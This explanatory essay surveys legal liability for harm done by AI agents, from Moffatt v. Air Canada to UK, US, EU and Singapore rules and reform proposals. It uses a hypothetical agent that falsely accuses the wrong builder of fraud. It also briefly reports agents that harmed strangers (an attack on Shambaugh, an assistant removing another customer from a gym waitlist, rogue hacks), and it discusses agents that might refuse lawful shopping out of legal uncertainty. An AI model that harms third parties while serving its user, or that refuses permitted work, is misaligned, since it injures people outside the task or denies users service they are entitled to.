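People who learn that an AI system has harmed them still need a legal claim against someone. The best-known ruling on who pays for an AI system's mistake came from a Canadian small claims tribunal in 2024. The tribunal awarded C$812.02 in a case about a chatbot that gave advice but took no action.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to another page on the website, which said that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

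Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada would not pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

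Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care without any evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

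The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. In calculating damages, Rivers therefore assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the figure Moffatt had heard by telephone. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal seems to have made two C$10 arithmetic errors against Moffatt, because its own figures give damages of C$670.88.

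The ruling has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, the tribunal is not a court. Moffatt was also unusually well placed, because the company that ran the chatbot had sold the tickets and Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

### A harder case

Suppose a homeowner pays a software company for a personal agent and asks it to recover a deposit from a builder who has disappeared. The agent finds a different builder with a similar name and posts a review accusing that builder of fraud. The second builder loses a £3,000 job.

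The builder has no contract with the homeowner or the software company. The homeowner didn't see the review before the agent posted it, and the company had never heard of the builder. In most places, the law is much clearer about Moffatt's claim than about the builder's.

### What UK regulators expect

The UK has no liability law written specifically for AI, so its regulators have been explaining how existing rules apply. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

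The guidance asks businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions, to test the agent before deployment, and to correct problems quickly. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's work. For an agent that handles refunds, the reviewer should check that its decisions reflect both the customer's statutory rights and any longer returns period the shop has promised.

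The CMA's guidance on AI agents is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks that law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers. The guidance does not call for records that customers could check, and the reviewer it describes works for the business.

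The four regulators in the DRCF then turned to personal agents, which act for individuals. Their joint statement of 30 October covers how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will work together. The DRCF cannot fine anyone itself. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, adds that it has no power to break a deadlock between its members.

The members do have strong powers of their own. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. The law firm Ashurst notes that an agent that gathers results from several websites may count as a search service under that Act, so a supplier could fall within Ofcom's remit even if it doesn't consider its product a search engine.

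On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. In the letter, published by the DRCF (2026), they update ministers on this work and set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. They want suppliers to approach them early and openly, and complain that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The letter does not bind suppliers, but it may matter later, because a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had not foreseen a problem.

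In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomes the letter but criticises the government for not publishing an equivalent position on agents that use public services. A mistake in a benefits claim can do far more damage than one in an online order, and the citizen cannot switch to another provider.

On 24 November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own expectations. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, although the FCA's rules apply mainly to firms it has authorised. The expectations are not rules, but a company whose agent gives investment advice or arranges loans may need the FCA's authorisation, and carrying on a regulated activity without it is a criminal offence. The law sets no upper limit on the fines the FCA can impose on authorised firms.

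None of this helps the builder much. Consumer law protects the homeowner as the software company's customer, but the builder is not a customer. The builder could complain to the data protection regulator about false information. However, the company might reply that the homeowner decided what the agent was for, and data protection law largely exempts private individuals' household activities. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned of gaps like this in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, that no single body coordinates them, and that some people will therefore get no redress.

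### How English courts might decide

The builder would probably do better in court. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

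SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the taskforce's main conclusion that existing law, including contract, negligence and defamation, can deal with most cases. The statement also limits the CMA's comparison with employees. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer usually has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was not careless. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system has no legal personality and so cannot commit a wrong.

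The comparison with employees therefore works for a business's duties to its own customers but not for harm to strangers. If the homeowner had employed a human assistant who posted the same review at work, the builder could have sued the homeowner as the employer. Because the homeowner used software, the builder has to show that a person or company did something wrong.

#### Negligence and defamation

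The taskforce expects careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care too, while the companies behind general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when someone else uses the model in a way that was unforeseeable or poorly tested. An agent sold for recovering money from tradespeople is a narrow application, and confusing two builders is an obvious risk. A general assistant that does the same job is harder to classify. Suppliers may therefore have a legal reason to keep their product descriptions vague.

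Negligence has another drawback for the builder, whose lost job is a purely financial loss. English courts seldom compensate such losses in negligence unless the defendant had in some way taken on responsibility towards the claimant. If the agent had instead sent a wrong command to the homeowner's heating system and flooded the flat below, the neighbour would have had a more ordinary claim for property damage.

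A defamation claim suits the builder better, since the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The hard part is deciding who published the review. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the taskforce thinks this depends heavily on the facts. Even a model developer that had only licensed its model might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. The builder should therefore write to the homeowner, the agent's supplier and the review site at once, so that none can later claim not to have known. Scott Shambaugh could likewise have written to the site that hosted the article about him.

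One defence for websites requires a "poster" with whom the site can correspond. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that it is unclear whom a court would treat as the poster of an AI-generated statement.

#### Several agents and several companies

The taskforce's final statement also discusses harm with many causes. Suppose five people's agents send so many requests to a small shop's website that it crashes, and any four of the agents would have been enough. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the crash, so none of the five operators meets the usual test for causation, that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act. A principle called *material contribution* can fill this gap. Courts have applied it mostly to industrial disease and medical negligence, so using it against these operators would be new. The shop would also have to show that each operator did something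 wrong.

Some organisations have legal duties that make them liable even when a supplier is at fault. If a hospital trust buys a faulty diagnostic tool that harms a patient, the trust is liable to the patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer. The patient does not have to work out which company made the mistake. These duties are rare and mostly apply to places such as hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes.

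Elsewhere, contracts between the companies will usually settle who bears the cost. This is efficient if the companies have similar bargaining power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. A company the size of PocketOS is unlikely to negotiate new terms with the developer of a leading model. Such a contract cannot take away a third party's claim, but it can leave the third party suing a company with no money.

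Businesses can also reduce their exposure with warnings. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise companies to make clear that a chatbot is AI, that it may be wrong, and that its views are not the company's. A warning might have weakened Moffatt's argument that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. But it seems a poor defense for a company that put the chatbot on its website for customers to use, and a warning to the user does not help a builder who never saw it.

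#### Liability without fault

Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer must compensate people for injury and some damage to property from a defective product, even if it took every care. The taskforce concludes that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. It would cover a faulty robot vacuum cleaner but not most standalone agents.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, wants to change this. Its consultation paper *Product liability* provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them. Under the proposals, a court could presume in exceptionally difficult cases that the product was defective unless the producer proved otherwise. Claimants could also recover for destroyed or corrupted data. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due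 in late 2027, so any change in the law is probably some years away.

### The United States

In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposed new laws on AI agents for now but warned companies not to hide behind the agents. Those positions are consistent if existing law is adequate. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and does not have to prove intent to deceive. But injured people cannot sue under that ban, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can investigate, as it is doing after the breach at Hugging Face, and order a company to change its conduct.

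Others are less satisfied with existing law. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* called the question of who must answer to consumers "wide open". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to give companies a stronger reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

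Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, and it applies to both the supplier and the homeowner.

AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the builder would still need to establish defamation or some other wrong. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. They may therefore recast the argument that the agent acted by itself as an argument that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and courts will have to separate the two. The deciding evidence will often be the supplier's test results and incident reports, which AB 316 does not require suppliers to keep.

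### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. IMDA's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, name the people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The framework is more specific about constraints than the UK guidance, but it creates no penalties and gives injured people no new legal claim. A court might still use it as evidence of what a careful deployer would do.

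The EU has separate laws for prevention and compensation. The AI Act, the preventive law, applies in stages. Since August 2026, suppliers of systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duties that matter most for evidence apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. These duties include automatic logging, which will be required from December 2027 at the earliest. Professional deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Most breaches carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

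The AI Act would do little for the builder. An agent that chases deposits is probably not high-risk, and the Act's duties for deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for personal purposes. The Act also has no scheme for compensating injured people. Ashurst's *AI* notes that the EU scrapped a proposed companion law meant to make civil claims easier.

The new Product Liability Directive fills part of that gap. According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. The directive covers products that come onto the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. Any injured individual can claim, whether or not they bought the product. They must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

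The Directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Rivers did something similar with the missing fare information, but the Directive makes it a rule across the EU.

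The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the claimant did not use for professional purposes. It would help the neighbour in the flooded flat but not the builder, whose lost job and damaged reputation are outside its scope. Agents that work on websites probably cause losses like the builder's far more often than they cause floods.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | Must someone prove fault? | Does it demand evidence of constraints? |
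|---|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law, with the CMA's guidance | Businesses that deal with consumers | Usually not | The guidance recommends tests and reviews, not records for outsiders |
| English negligence law | Anyone who owed the injured person a duty of care | Yes | Only what a court orders a party to disclose |
| UK Consumer Protection Act | Producers, mostly of physical products | No, but the claimant must prove a defect | No |
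| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Most businesses | The FTC need not prove intent | The FTC can demand documents |
| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | Depends on the claim | No |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations, voluntarily | It creates no liability | It recommends tests and monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and professional deployers | It provides no compensation | Yes, for high-risk systems |
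| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some sellers | No, but the claimant must prove a defect | A court can order disclosure and presume a defect after a refusal |

### Agency law as a model

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with claims like the builder's. Kolt starts from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as estate agents. Like an estate agent working for a seller, a homeowner's software has information the homeowner lacks and some freedom in how to do the job. Kolt finds the comparison more useful for identifying problems than for preventing them.

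Agency law also makes principals answerable for much of what their agents do with their authority. Applied directly, it would have the accused builder seek compensation from the homeowner. That is a weak result, because the homeowner authorised the recovery of a deposit from one builder, not an accusation against another, and could not inspect the software. A human agent who defames somebody is also personally liable, so the victim can sue both the agent and the principal, but software has no money to pay damages.

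The model fits better if the law treats the software company as the agent. The company would then owe duties to the homeowner and answer to the builder for its own wrongs. Several current proposals would adopt part of this approach. Stanford HAI recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas like finance and health. The draft AI AGENT Act, according to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), would require an agent with access to a user's email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would.

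A duty of loyalty helps protect users from hidden commissions, but it does not protect third parties. The assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list was, if anything, too loyal to its user. The duty needs a limit to protect third parties, as it has for human agents, who may not break the law for a client.

### Objective standards

Much of the law depends on what a person intended or knew, which makes little sense for software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should instead judge AI by objective standards, such as whether the people who designed and deployed it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. The builder would not need to show that anyone, human or artificial, meant to accuse the wrong person.

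American courts sometimes express reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent accuses the wrong person in one in 50,000 complaints, and each mistake costs £3,000. P × L is then £3,000 ÷ 50,000, or 6p per complaint. If matching a builder's registration number before posting costs 2p and would prevent the mistake, a company that skips the check is careless and should pay.

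If the check costs 10p, leaving it out is reasonable, and the builder bears the £3,000 loss. The builder would also struggle to bring the first kind of case, since only the company knows its error rate and the cost of the check. An objective standard removes the need to prove intention, but claimants need access to the company's records to use it.

Product liability law has a related difficulty. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc argues that the traditional test for a defect suits fixed conditions, not products that exhibit "behavior". A crack in a ladder is a fixed condition, but it is harder to say whether an agent is defective if it handles 49,999 complaints correctly and one badly. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but not for products.

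### Agents designed to obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should prevent more of the harm beforehand by designing agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even on their principal's orders. The law could place duties on such an agent without giving it rights. They worry most about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for their users as loyally as they carry out lawful tasks. If a homeowner deliberately asked for false reviews of a rival, a law-following agent would refuse.

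Even an agent that knew defamation law would probably still have posted the review of the wrong builder, because it had confused two names and the accusation looked true on the facts it had. The proposal also leaves the builder without compensation, unless a court can treat the agent's breach as grounds for a claim against the company or the homeowner.

Uncertain law is a further problem. Two levels of the federal courts disagreed about whether Perplexity's Assistant could enter Amazon's store, so an agent designed to refuse anything possibly illegal might have refused to shop there. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this difficulty by focusing on a core set of serious laws. This focus also makes enforcement easier, because a developer can more easily test whether an agent refuses to hack a server or commit fraud than whether it follows every local rule on consumer reviews. Outsiders would need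 to see those tests, or the instruction to follow the law would be another one they have to take on trust.

### Strict liability with insurance

A simpler rule would make the agent's supplier pay for wrongful harm to strangers, whether or not the supplier was careless. The builder would have to prove that the agent posted a false accusation and that the accusation caused the loss, but would not need to prove the supplier's error rate. The supplier could recover the money from a homeowner who had deliberately misled the agent.

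Strict liability may affect precautions less than it seems to. With an expected loss of 6p per complaint, a supplier would still pay for the 2p check and skip the 10p one. It does change who bears the remaining loss. The supplier can spread that loss across every complaint its customers make, at 6p each, while the builder has no way to spread a loss of £3,000. Strict liability also gives the supplier a reason to look for cheaper checks that no court would know to ask about.

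Compulsory insurance would ensure that the supplier could pay. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is an existing model. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first, so the victim does not have to prove which software failed. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

If the deposit agent files ten million complaints a year and makes one mistake in 50,000, the insurer would expect 200 claims a year, costing £600,000. If a faulty update raised the error rate to one in 500 for a week, that week's complaints, about 200,000, would produce 400 claims costing £1.2 million, or two years' expected cost. An insurer would want staged updates, enforced limits and reliable logs before covering such a risk. It could then check constraints that the builder cannot check.

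Insurers may not want this business. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Without reliable figures on how often agents cause harm, insurers have to guess at premiums. Strict liability could also lead suppliers to remove useful functions. If one false review costs £3,000, a supplier may stop its agent from posting any reviews, including accurate ones that would have protected other homeowners. Losing useful functions seems acceptable for payments, deletions and public accusations, which can seriously harm strangers, but less so for ordinary searches and bookings.

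Insurance also depends on somebody identifying the agent. Car owners must register their vehicles and display number plates, whereas the agent that attacked Shambaugh had only an account name. In the UK, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Suppliers of agents could pay into a similar fund. However, careful companies would object to paying for anonymous strangers, and the fund would have to confirm that an agent was involved.

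An agent that somebody assembles from free software may have no obvious supplier to insure. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, since volunteers who give code away cannot be expected to insure everyone who runs it. The nearest equivalent of a supplier is the person who combines the parts and gives the agent its accounts. That person has more control over the agent than the homeowner had over a finished product, so the law can reasonably expect more of them.
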